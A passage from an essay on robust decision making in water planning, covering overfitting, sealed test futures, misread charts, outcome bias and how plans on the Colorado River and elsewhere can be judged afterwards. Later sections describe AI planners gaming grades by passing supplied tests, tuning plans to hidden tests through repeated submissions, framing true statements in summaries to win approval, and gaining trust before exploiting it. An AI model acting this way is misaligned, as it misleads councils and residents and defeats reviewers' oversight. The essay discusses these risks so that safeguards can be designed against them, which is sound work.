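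A small, well-chosen training set can work as well as a larger one. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, divided 97 climate projections for northern California into 50 for designing reservoir rules and 47 for testing them. In 13 of the 50, existing rules did much worse than rules designed with perfect foresight. Rules trained on those 13 did better across the test futures than rules trained on the other 37. They did about as well as rules trained on all 50, and training them took about 9,700 hours of computing instead of 24,500. Adding dry futures in which existing rules already did fairly well led to rules that did worse in wet test futures.

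Cohen and colleagues warn that rare extremes make overfitting hard to avoid, because a training set contains few of them and each is partly due to chance. They also acknowledge that their training and test futures are not fully independent, because some come from climate models that share components. They kept only the rules that beat current practice in every test future. An agency that wanted to adopt one of these rules would need a third set of futures to test it fairly, because the test futures had already helped select it.

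### When the conditions change as well

Testing a plan on new futures drawn in the same way as the old ones can show whether it did well by luck, but not how it would do if conditions differed from those assumed. In *Beyond optimality*, Herman, Zeff and colleagues (2014) studied four North Carolina water utilities and found that plans that were optimal under expected conditions could do significantly worse after modest changes in water supply or the economy. The plans depended heavily on how fast demand grew, and cutting the projected growth rate from about 3 percent a year to 2.4 percent would have made the utilities much more robust.

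In *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization* (2017), Trindade, Reed and colleagues addressed this by including a broad sample of uncertain conditions in the search itself. This substantially improved the robustness of the individual utilities and the region, and changed the apparent trade-offs between goals. It also reduced conflicts in which protecting one utility harmed another.

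*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) reports a test of neural-network policies on 2.56 million new simulated paths, ten times as many as the networks trained on. The results followed the same pattern as in training, and larger training sets made them less variable. With that much simulated data, overfitting was not a serious problem. But the training and test paths came from the same assumed distribution, so the test could not show whether that distribution was right.

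*InFlow* (2026) compares rules for storing water for hydropower on 3,000 new inflow paths, first under expected conditions and then under stressed ones. Under expected conditions, the robust rules cost slightly more on average but made bad years much less costly. When the dry season was worse than modeled, the robust rules no longer cost more on average and still protected against bad years. Testing on new paths under expected conditions alone would not have shown this.

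### Held-back futures for AI planners

Overfitting is a greater danger when an AI system writes the plan, because it can try far more variants than an engineer and may have been trained on the scores its plans received. By 2026, researchers had seen AI models learn to earn high grades without doing the task as intended, for example by writing software that passes the supplied tests but does not work in general. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raises the grade. The fourth of the six premises, that nobody has tuned the plan to the tests, is therefore unlikely to hold unless reviewers guard against such tuning.

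Reviewers can start by dividing the futures into an open set and a set they keep sealed until the planner has finished. The planner may use the open set as often as it likes, and reviewers can explain exactly where and why its plans fail. Robust decision making depends on this kind of revision.

RAND tested the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's revised plans in the same 200 futures that had exposed the first plan's weaknesses. Failures fell from about 120 to 25. Luck probably contributed little to this improvement, because people had designed only a few revisions, for reasons they could explain. If an AI system had revised the plan 10,000 times against those futures, the same improvement would be much weaker evidence that the plan would work in other futures.

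A sealed set of futures loses its value if the planner can keep submitting plans and seeing their scores. The planner can change one number in the plan, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. After enough rounds, the planner has tuned the plan to those futures without ever seeing them.

Reviewers can calculate how many futures they need to guard against this. Suppose they want to be 95 percent sure that a plan's score is no more than 5 percentage points above its true success rate. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that

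*n* = ln(*K*/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

random futures are enough, where *K* is the number of different plans the planner might submit, depending on the answers it gets. If it submits one plan, *K* is 1. If it may submit ten, hears only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, *K* is 10, because the only answer that leads to another submission is "fail". If it sees each score to the nearest percent, it could respond to each of the 101 possible scores with a different plan, so *K* is about 101⁹.

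| Submissions to the sealed test | Futures needed |
|---|---|
| One plan | 600 |
| Up to ten plans, told only whether each passed | 1,060 |
| Up to ten plans, told each score to the nearest percent | 8,900 |

These figures are for the worst case, and most planners would learn much less from their scores. The figures still suggest that reviewers should withhold detailed scores on the sealed set and explain results using the open one.

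Reviewers can also draw a new sealed set of futures for each round, so that a planner can't learn about the chance peculiarities of the next set from earlier scores. They still need to limit resubmissions, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a plan must succeed in at least 85 percent of 400 futures to pass. A plan whose true success rate is 80 percent has about a 0.6 percent chance of passing. If a planner submits 100 such plans and their errors are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass. Requiring any plan that passes to do so again in another 400 futures would reduce the chance that any of them is accepted to about 0.4 percent. A plan whose true success rate is 90 percent would almost always pass both times.

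A computer can easily generate new futures, but a planner may know how the program does it. If the program never produces a drought longer than six years, the planner can ignore longer droughts and still pass, however often reviewers replace the set. Some of the sealed futures should therefore come from a different source. In a test like the one for the Colorado River, reviewers could withhold all the sequences based on the drought of 1576 to 1600 and let the planner work with the other four sources.

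Keeping the test futures secret is awkward in a public decision, because residents and rival agencies need to check the test. The reviewers could publish the simulator and the pass mark in advance, then draw the random numbers that generate the sealed futures in public, after the planner has submitted its plan. After the test, they can release every future and every result. Historical records do not allow this, because the planner may already have seen them in its training data, and reviewers cannot generate new ones for the same river.

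## What decision makers understand of the results

After a plan has passed a well-designed test, people still have to decide whether to adopt it. Few of them will look at the database of runs. Most will see charts and a written summary instead. The last of the six premises is that decision makers understand the charts and summary, and researchers have studied this understanding much less than the methods for producing the results.

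### Charts and how people misread them

Suppose the city has three plans and four goals. The table gives each plan's average results across the ensemble.

| Plan | Years without restrictions | Average monthly bill | Natural summer flow left for fish | Shortage in the worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 94% | $70 | 40% | 30% of demand |
| Recycling plant | 91% | $78 | 65% | 12% of demand |
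| Lawn replacement | 86% | $56 | 70% | 22% of demand |

A table like this works for three plans but not for hundreds, so analysts often use a parallel-axis chart, which has one vertical axis for each goal, usually with the best result at the top. Each plan is a line that crosses each axis at the height of its result for that goal. The reservoir's line would start at the top of the first axis, drop to about a third of the way up the second, and reach the bottom of the last two. The lawn plan's line would start at the bottom, rise to the top of the second and third axes, and end just below the middle of the fourth. The two lines cross between the first and second axes because the reservoir is more reliable and the lawn plan is cheaper. If one line stayed above another on every axis, the upper plan would dominate the lower one.

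Software commonly scales each axis to run from the worst result to the best, so an 8-point difference in reliability looks as large as a 30-point difference in river flow. The order of the axes matters too, because readers can easily see a conflict only between neighbouring axes. With four goals, only three of the six pairs are neighbours. In this chart, the bill and the worst shortage are not next to each other, so readers could miss the main argument about the recycling plant, which has the highest bill and the smallest shortage.

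A tradeoff curve plots only two goals and shows how much worse a plan must do on one to do better on the other. The recycling plant costs $22 a month more than the lawn plan but reduces the worst shortage from 22 percent of demand to 12 percent. The reservoir would not appear on this curve, because the lawn plan is cheaper and has a smaller worst shortage. A council that saw only the curve could drop the reservoir, its most reliable plan, without realizing it. In the workshop mentioned earlier, seven of nine water managers chose a different plan after seeing four goals instead of two.

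In a heat map of robustness, each row is a plan, each column is a goal, and the colour of each cell shows the share of futures in which the plan meets that goal. Readers can quickly find a plan's weak points, but they cannot tell how often it meets all its goals at once. A plan that meets each of four goals in 80 percent of futures might meet all four in as many as 80 percent or as few as 20 percent, depending on how much its failures overlap.

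A scenario box describes the conditions that usually make a plan fail. Readers may assume that the plan is safe outside the box, and they may also think the conditions inside it are likely because the description is vivid. Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, warned about this second mistake at a seminar for California water planners, reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). People may find a hot, urbanised future more believable than a hot future, although adding a detail cannot make a description more probable.

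### Eighty percent of futures and an 80 percent chance

The most serious misreading is to take "succeeds in 80 percent of futures" as an 80 percent chance of success. The water utility's plan succeeded in 800 of 1,000 futures, but its chance of success depends on how likely low inflow with fast growth is. The plan has about an 86 percent chance of success if that combination has a 10 percent probability, and about a 55 percent chance if it has a 50 percent probability.

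People on the Colorado River had a particular reason to mistake robustness scores for likelihoods of success. The Bureau of Reclamation used to report risks as percentages of simulated futures. Its robustness scores look the same, but it intends them for ranking plans. A manager used to reading such percentages as risks could not tell from the number alone that its meaning had changed.

A failure threshold is harder to misread because people can compare it with the flow record. Nolie Templeton, an analyst at the Central Arizona Project, which supplies water to Phoenix and Tucson, told Jenkins that the idea of critical thresholds had resonated within the agency.

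### Learning the method on the Colorado River

When RAND's researchers first explained the method to the states' technical staff in 2012, the abstract ideas from decision science baffled them. Carly Jerla, who led the bureau's modelling team, later told Jenkins that perhaps nobody on the bureau's side had really understood either.

The bureau made a much larger effort in 2023. Between May and November its modellers gave six webinars on the river model, river flows, reservoir operations and decision making under deep uncertainty. The participants included tribes, states, cities, irrigation districts, environmental groups and Mexico. In November the bureau opened the public web tool, which came with hundreds of operating plans. Users can also design their own plans, set their own goals, and see how often and under what conditions a plan fails. The tool displays the plans on parallel-axis charts.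 Jenkins says these look like tangled yarn to a first-time user, but he thinks they become informative with practice.

By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 custom plans. At least 435 users had therefore never created one, although they may have learned from existing plans. The bureau assumes that many users gained valuable knowledge, based on their number and their steady use over two years. But use doesn't prove understanding, since someone can open a chart every week and still mistake its percentages for probabilities.

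The evidence is better for a smaller group. Conservation groups and federal agencies used the tool to shape the two plans that protected Lake Powell best in the draft. Some of those users probably understood the results well, though a user can also raise a plan's score by trial and error without knowing why it improved.

Decision makers can also find the results disappointing once they understand them. Templeton said that the method never gives a yes or no, only "It depends". Laura Lamdin, an engineer at the Metropolitan Water District in Southern California, told Jenkins that many people would like a magic strategy, but that the tool was useful for quickly testing ideas.

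### Experiments with scenarios and forecasts

Few experiments have tested what people do with such results. Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, and all three used students. Two examined confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and participants rated their own decisions as better. According to Parker, experiments are scarce because few people make these decisions, their time is expensive, and the work is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

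*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) came closer to a real planning problem. It asked participants to recommend a fishery management plan that balanced economic and environmental goals. Parker, one of the researchers, said at the seminar that participants could explore 18 of the 79 possible policy combinations. All 18 had fairly high expected value, and five were also robust. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a dashboard that showed either distinct scenarios or forecasts with probabilities.

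The two groups explored the plans in similar ways and found plans with high expected value equally often. But the scenario group chose robust plans significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they tended to picture a single future and plan for it.

This is good evidence that a change in presentation can change a decision. Whether the new decision is better depends on the plans. All 18 had fairly high expected value, so participants gave up little by choosing a robust one. If the robust plan had been like the cautious plan C in the earlier example, which gave up large gains in most futures, the same attention to worst cases might have led people to a poor choice. The experiment measured which plans people chose and did not directly test whether they understood the results.

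Parker and colleagues studied the descriptions that scenario discovery produces. In two experiments, people preferred descriptions that combined uncertain factors to become simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the factors were similar. So a council might welcome a description that sets a limit on the sum of two construction costs, but not one that sets a limit on a weighted sum of population growth and river inflow. The researchers also interviewed experts, who found traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what to study. The experts thought the computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing tradeoffs and choosing a plan.

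RAND had found something similar in workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) summarises surveys of the participants, who included managers, technical staff, local elected officials and residents. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenario discovery. The four traditional scenarios combined a wetter or drier climate with the agency meeting or missing its own targets. The table shows how participants rated two of the approaches.

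| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The last row is a problem for the sixth premise, because participants thought the more useful approach was also the one they could not explain to the people in charge. These are opinions from one agency's workshops, though, and people can misjudge what they or others understand.

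A fourth workshop compared ways of displaying the results of robust decision making. Participants preferred a scatter plot, with one dot for each future, to a histogram. Afterwards, 75 percent thought the agency's planners were better able to manage the effects of climate change than they had believed before, and 35 percent thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious. Forty percent also thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, which is harder to interpret.

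Running a plan through 200 futures can show that the agency would do worse than expected in a dry climate, which is a sound reason to think bad outcomes more likely. It provides no new evidence about whether the climate will become drier. Some participants, though, may have seen that the plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures and taken 60 percent as its chance of failing. The reported answers do not show which participants reasoned in which way.

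### Why institutions may ignore modelled futures

People can also understand a result and do nothing about it. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026), the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton argues that formally modelled climate futures often fail to guide institutions partly because decision makers can't easily imagine them. A future has more influence when people can picture it, connect its events in a story, discuss it with colleagues, and regard it as a legitimate subject for planning. Numbers can also make a model seem more precise than it is. Clayton therefore recommends developing stories and calculations together, while keeping the uncertainty explicit.

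This proposed framework draws on research into memory and organisations, but still needs testing on real decisions. It also carries a risk that Parker described, which is that people may think a future is more likely than it is because they can easily picture it. On the Colorado River, failing to imagine possible futures was probably a minor obstacle by 2026, since the states were mainly arguing about who should give up water.

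### When an AI system summarises the tests

A city that asks an AI system for a plan may also ask it to summarise the test results, since it can turn thousands of runs into two readable pages within minutes. This could help with the difficulty the Inland Empire participants reported, because the system could explain a scenario box in plain language, answer a council member's questions, and redraw a chart on request.

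It could also steer the council toward different plans using only true statements. From the city's results, it could write that the reservoir is the most reliable plan and costs $8 a month less than recycling, that recycling has by far the smallest worst-year shortage, or that lawn replacement has the lowest bill and leaves the most water for fish.

The choice of chart, goal and comparison can also influence the council. A tradeoff curve of bills against shortages would leave out the reservoir. Requiring 90 percent of years to be free of restrictions would rule out the lawn plan, while requiring 85 percent would not. Recycling looks expensive beside the lawn plan, which costs $22 less, but reasonable beside the reservoir. Parker notes that people tend to avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and to accept more of it when they see them as losses. A summary could therefore influence the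 council by describing the same result as success in four futures out of five or as failure in one out of five.

If developers train an AI system partly on whether people approve its plans, it may learn which summaries win approval, without any intention to mislead. The fisheries experiment and the RAND workshops did not involve AI-written summaries, so they are only indirect evidence of how large this effect would be. But the fisheries participants chose differently after the researchers changed the display, even though nobody was promoting a particular plan. A system that could try thousands of displays might have a larger effect.

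A summary can also mislead by leaving out uncertainty. At the same seminar as Parker, RAND researcher Jody Wong gave the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. A later investigation found that the dossier had omitted expressions of uncertainty in the intelligence or had not made them clear enough. An AI system could make a similar change by turning "usually fails below 90 percent of normal inflow" into "safe above 90 percent". A council member who read only the summary would have no reason to question that claim.

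### Fixed reports and independent readers

The simplest safeguard is for reviewers to decide what the report will contain before they see the plan. They would set the pass marks, choose the charts and the rival plans, and fix the range of each axis. For example, the council might run the reliability axis from 80 to 100 percent whatever the results. An ordinary program that the planner does not control would then fill in the report from the stored runs. The planner could add its own charts in a separate section, since a fixed format may have no place for an unexpected harm.

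The report should explain any share of futures it gives. Beside "succeeds in 80 percent of futures", the utility's report could list the conditions in which the plan usually fails and give the plan's chance of success under two different beliefs about those conditions, 86 percent and 55 percent. People would then see that the chance of success depends on a judgment they have to make themselves.

Reviewers can also write down their concerns individually before they read the planner's summary or meet as a group. Parker recommends this order for brainstorming because people who discuss each idea as it comes up produce fewer ideas than they would alone. Writing concerns down first would also let the council see which ones the summary failed to address. A second AI system could then use the same runs to make the best honest case for a rival plan, so that council members see more than one selection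 of true statements about the results.

Finally, the council can test comprehension before the vote by asking its members a few questions with known answers. For example, it could ask how likely the plan is to succeed, given that it succeeded in 80 percent of the futures. A member who answers "80 percent" has mistaken the share of futures for a probability and needs another explanation.

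## Whether a robust decision can be checked afterwards

Suppose the council adopts a plan that succeeded in 80 percent of the simulated futures, and ten years later the city runs short of water. The plan failed in one simulated future out of five, so the shortage is consistent with the score. Neither the shortage nor ten good years could show whether the score was right, because only one future happens and the analysts never assigned it a probability.

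Weather forecasters are easier to check because they make many forecasts and give a chance each time. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score,

(1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the stated chance of an event and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on five days as 90, 70, 20, 60 and 10 percent, and it rains on the first two. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, so the score is 0.102. Lower is better, and someone who said 50 percent every day would score 0.25.

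The council can't put its plan's 80 percent into this formula because the figure is a share of chosen futures. Even if it could, it would have only one case to score. The Bureau of Reclamation can check its short-range projections every year, whereas a 30-year plan produces only one result in 30 years. In slides on its draft *Review of the Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2020), the bureau compared its projections for 2017 with what happened. Its January projection of Lake Powell's level at the end of September was 20.6 feet too low, its April projection was 12.6 feet too high, and its August projection was 2.2 feet too high.

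### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know that luck played a part. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the man had survived and −0.05 when they read that he had died.

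Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but their own ratings had shown the bias. In 2023 Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online and found that results still influenced the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

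Baron and Hershey also asked participants to rate choices between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300 on a scale from −30 to 30. Participants rated the gamble at 7.5 if it won and −6.5 if it lost. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a council that picks a cautious water plan can expect residents to judge its decision less favorably if the next decades are wet and they see what an ambitious plan would have earned.

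Decision analysts prefer to judge a decision by how it was made. *Man vs machine* (2020), an experimental study of how people and a computer steer a well through uncertain rock layers, defines a good decision as one that is consistent with the available choices, the information and the goals. Observers can identify such a decision before they know its result if someone has recorded all three.

A planner can use this standard to excuse any failure. After every drought, the city's advisers could say that their process was sound and they had bad luck with the river. Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was, especially when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not and has a motive to hide them. An AI planner may well meet both conditions.

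Results are also some evidence of how well a city planned. If sound planning succeeds 90 percent of the time and careless planning 60 percent, a resident who initially thought both equally likely should put the chance that the city planned soundly at 60 percent after a success and 20 percent after a failure. One failure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the planning was careless.

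The council should record the ranges it tested, the futures it excluded and why, and the plans it rejected, so that the investigation can compare the failure with that record. If the city runs out of water in a drought no worse than one recorded in tree rings, and the analysts had left such droughts out to save time, the process was at fault. If the cause was a mechanism that no hydrologist had described, the process may not have been at fault.

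### Whether the future lay inside the ensemble

Analysts can check whether the conditions that arrived were among those they had tested. Conditions outside the ensemble show that the ranges were too narrow, but finding them inside is much weaker evidence that the ranges were well chosen, because a wide ensemble includes almost anything. For example, American Rivers' *Colorado River Futures* describes a study of the river that used two sets of flows, one averaging about 2 million acre-feet a year more than the river carried in the previous 20 years and the other nearly 3 million less.

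The 2007 guidelines for Lake Powell and Lake Mead are now old enough to check, although the bureau based them on conventional projections rather than robust decision making. Carly Jerla, who co-wrote the bureau's 2020 review, said that the reservoir levels and releases were "all within the range of what we were projecting" (Pitzer 2020, *Milestone Colorado River management plan mostly worked amid epic drought, review finds*).

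The reservoir levels were inside the range partly by luck. Inkstain's *Happy New Water Year, where'd all that Colorado River water go?* (2020) reports that the river had carried about 1.2 million acre-feet a year less than the long-term average used in the projections, while people had used about 1 million less than projected. Over 12 years, the shortfalls added up to 14.4 million acre-feet of flow and 12 million of use, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Anyone who compared only the reservoir levels would have concluded that the model's inputs were about right. Analysts therefore need to check each uncertain factor separately.

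The bureau concluded that the guidelines had been "largely effective" but noted a need for more robust measures to protect the reservoirs. Officials in the basin disagreed about the results. Chris Harris of the Colorado River Board of California thought keeping the two reservoirs about half full through a long drought was a sign of success. Amy Haas of the Upper Colorado River Commission pointed out to Pitzer that Lake Powell had been required to release 9 million acre-feet a year from 2015 to 2019 despite poor inflows. They judged success by different standards, and the results could not show which standard was right.

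How well the guidelines appeared to have worked also depended on when they were judged. In 2020, a reviewer who relied on results would have rated them well. Lake Mead fell to its lowest recorded level on August 7, 2026, according to Eos, and by then the bureau itself had said the guidelines were not robust enough.

People also did not carry out exactly the plan that the bureau analysed in 2007. The bureau's *Review of the Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2021) credits water users with leaving nearly 3.2 million acre-feet in Lake Mead under a banking scheme in the guidelines. Seven conservation groups pointed out in *Comments on U.S. Bureau of Reclamation's 7.D. Review Draft Report* (2020) that use of the scheme was larger than anticipated. The states also added drought plans in 2019. Some of the success therefore came from later decisions.

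The groups had asked the bureau to examine whether the original analysis covered a wide enough range of climate and demand conditions. The bureau assessed the guidelines' results in detail, but it had excluded the process it used to develop them from the scope of its review. Decision analysts would have examined that process first.

### Testing a failure condition once it occurs

If a failure condition occurs, people can check whether the plan fails, even though the condition is not a forecast. RAND's 2012 finding that Lake Mead tended to fall below 1,000 feet in dry conditions is a good candidate for such a check.

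Those conditions have held so far. Kartha, who manages Colorado River programs at the Central Arizona Project, puts the river's average at 14.6 million acre-feet a year over 119 years, just under RAND's long-term limit of 15 million. The average over the last 25 years is 12.4 million, below even RAND's limit of 13 million for an eight-year drought. The rules signed in August 2026 describe a fall in Lake Mead below 1,010 feet as a future possibility, so the lake was apparently still above that level then.

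This does not refute the finding, because the simulations ran to 2060 and the states have agreed to further cuts since 2012, but it does not confirm it either. A RAND text reposted by Water Politics gave a looser version, in which water deliveries would probably be threatened if flows fell further and severe dryness lasted eight years or more. The cuts ordered for 2027 fit that description, but "threatened" is so vague that the prediction could hardly have failed.

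Analysts could run a stricter test by putting the actual flows, demand and agreed cuts since 2012 into the simulator and comparing the simulated reservoir levels with the measured ones. They would not need probabilities, because the conditions in those years are now known. A large gap would point to an error in the simulator, while a small one would suggest that the later cuts explain why Lake Mead has not fallen further.

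The bureau's latest finding may be tested within a decade. The bureau expects the preferred plan to fail at Lake Powell if the river averages 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less from 2027 to 2036. An expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Colorado River Faces 'Devastating Consequences' If Another Dry Winter Lands, Experts Warn* says the river has carried about 10 million a year since 2020. That rough figure is lower than the bureau's average of 11.1 million for the five years to 2025, perhaps because it includes the very dry year of 2026. If the next decade is similar, people will learn whether the threshold was right.

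The 20-year period covered by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan has ended. The agency changed its plan after seeing RAND's analysis, so its actual costs are not a direct test of RAND's findings about the original. But a researcher could put the conditions of 2005 to 2025 into RAND's model and run both the original plan and the one the agency carried out.

### Replaying past decisions

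In a replay, analysts return to an old decision, apply the method using only what people knew at the time, and compare the result with the actual decision. For the 2007 guidelines, they could use the flow records, reconstructions of past droughts and demand projections that existed then. They could test all the plans under discussion, including Conservation Before Shortage. The conservation groups had asked the bureau to consider whether this alternative anticipated measures that the states adopted later. The analysts would then test the chosen plan and its rivals against the flows that actually occurred.

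Replays of whole public decisions like this seem to be rare, and an unbiased one is hard to design because analysts who know that a long drought followed will be tempted to include long droughts. They could reduce the temptation by writing down a rule for setting ranges and applying it to dozens of old plans on different rivers, including some rivers that turned out wetter than expected. That would also show how much the method would have cost cities that never needed its protection.

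Simulated decisions avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers know the true odds and can hide them from the decision rule. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares rules that treat estimated probabilities as correct with robust rules, which allow for errors in them. The rule that treated estimates as correct ranked first on average across all the possible true probabilities, while robust rules gave better worst-case results. The best worst-case result came from a moderate level of caution, 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports robust rules for people who most want to avoid a very bad result, but only up to a moderate level of caution.

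Repetition also makes results more informative. *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (2020) gives people and a computer the same simulated drilling decisions and the same information. Each result reflects both skill and chance, but the average over many rounds should reflect the quality of the decisions.

A replay has an added weakness when it is used to test an AI system, because the system may already have learned from the events being replayed. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a replay can mislead. It ranked four AI trading agents on market history from 2020 to 2026, which they had also used to develop their strategies, and then ran them through nine simulated futures to the end of 2035. The median correlation between the historical ranking and the rankings in the simulated futures was −0.8, and the agent that ranked first on the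 historical data came first in only one of the nine futures.

With only four agents, a random ordering would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six, and the nine futures are not independent tests. The result is a reason to be cautious about replays on familiar data, but it doesn't prove that they usually rank AI systems backwards. A comparison with simple rules was more informative. Dividing the money equally among 15 assets and rebalancing every ten trading days beat the agents in 31 of 36 runs. A replay of water plans should likewise include a simple alternative, such as keeping the current rules and adding a fixed safety margin.

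### Comparing groups with and without the method

Controlled comparisons come closest to showing what the method itself changes. One example is the fisheries experiment by Gong and colleagues, described earlier. It measured people's choices, so it can't show whether real fisheries would do better.

The Inland Empire workshops involved a real decision but had no comparison group. Lempert reports that support for early investment in water efficiency rose, and that the analysis helped the agency decide to make such investments. Support might also have risen after any long discussion of drought with outside experts.

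*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) addresses the deeper objection that experiments may not suit such methods well. It defends experiments by distinguishing direct replications, which repeat the same set-up, from conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way. For robust decision making, a conceptual replication might use the two types of display from the fisheries task but ask water managers to choose a reservoir plan.

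A trial that measured real results would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of water utilities that use ordinary planning suffer a serious shortage within ten years, and robust decision making would halve that share. Researchers would need about 200 utilities in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of the utilities went through the same droughts. As far as the published record shows, no agency has run a trial like this, and Lempert himself lists a fuller evaluation of the method's effects as work still to be done.

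### A track record for AI planners

People often come to trust an adviser whose past advice worked out. Building trust this way would take too long for an AI system that writes 30-year plans. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 of its plans fail, reviewers would need to see 59 independent plans finish without a failure. By then developers would have replaced the system many times, so the record would be for a version that nobody used any more.

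Good results can also hide a planner that has stopped working. In one future simulated by Luo and colleagues, an agent kept earning high returns after its library of trading signals had collapsed. Its holdings had drifted toward equal amounts of everything, so the returns came from the market and the agent's research added little. Luo and colleagues noticed this only because they had recorded the agent's actions as well as its returns.

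Most of the usable evidence will therefore come from conditional findings that people can test within a few years. Before the city adopts the lawn plan, reviewers could have the AI system commit to several, such as that summer demand will fall by a stated amount if a tenth of residents replace their lawns, or that the wells will stay level if pumping stays at 20 units a year. If there were ten independent findings, a planner that is right 95 percent of the time would have about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right, while one that is right 70 percent of the time would have about a 3 percent chance.

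The findings have to be hard enough to predict that the planner could get them wrong. As with signposts, people should choose what the planner has to predict and compare its answers with a simple extrapolation. They should also score only findings whose conditions have occurred, since a prediction about what would happen in a severe drought can't be tested in a wet year.

A planner's early accuracy is weak evidence that it is right about slow mechanisms. In the earlier groundwater example, well readings would reveal the error within three years. But if lawn water took ten years to reach the aquifer, the planner could get every early finding right and still be wrong about the wells. A planner that wanted to win trust before exploiting it would also be accurate at first. A good early record can justify the next reversible step in a plan, but it is much weaker support for a step the city cannot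 undo.
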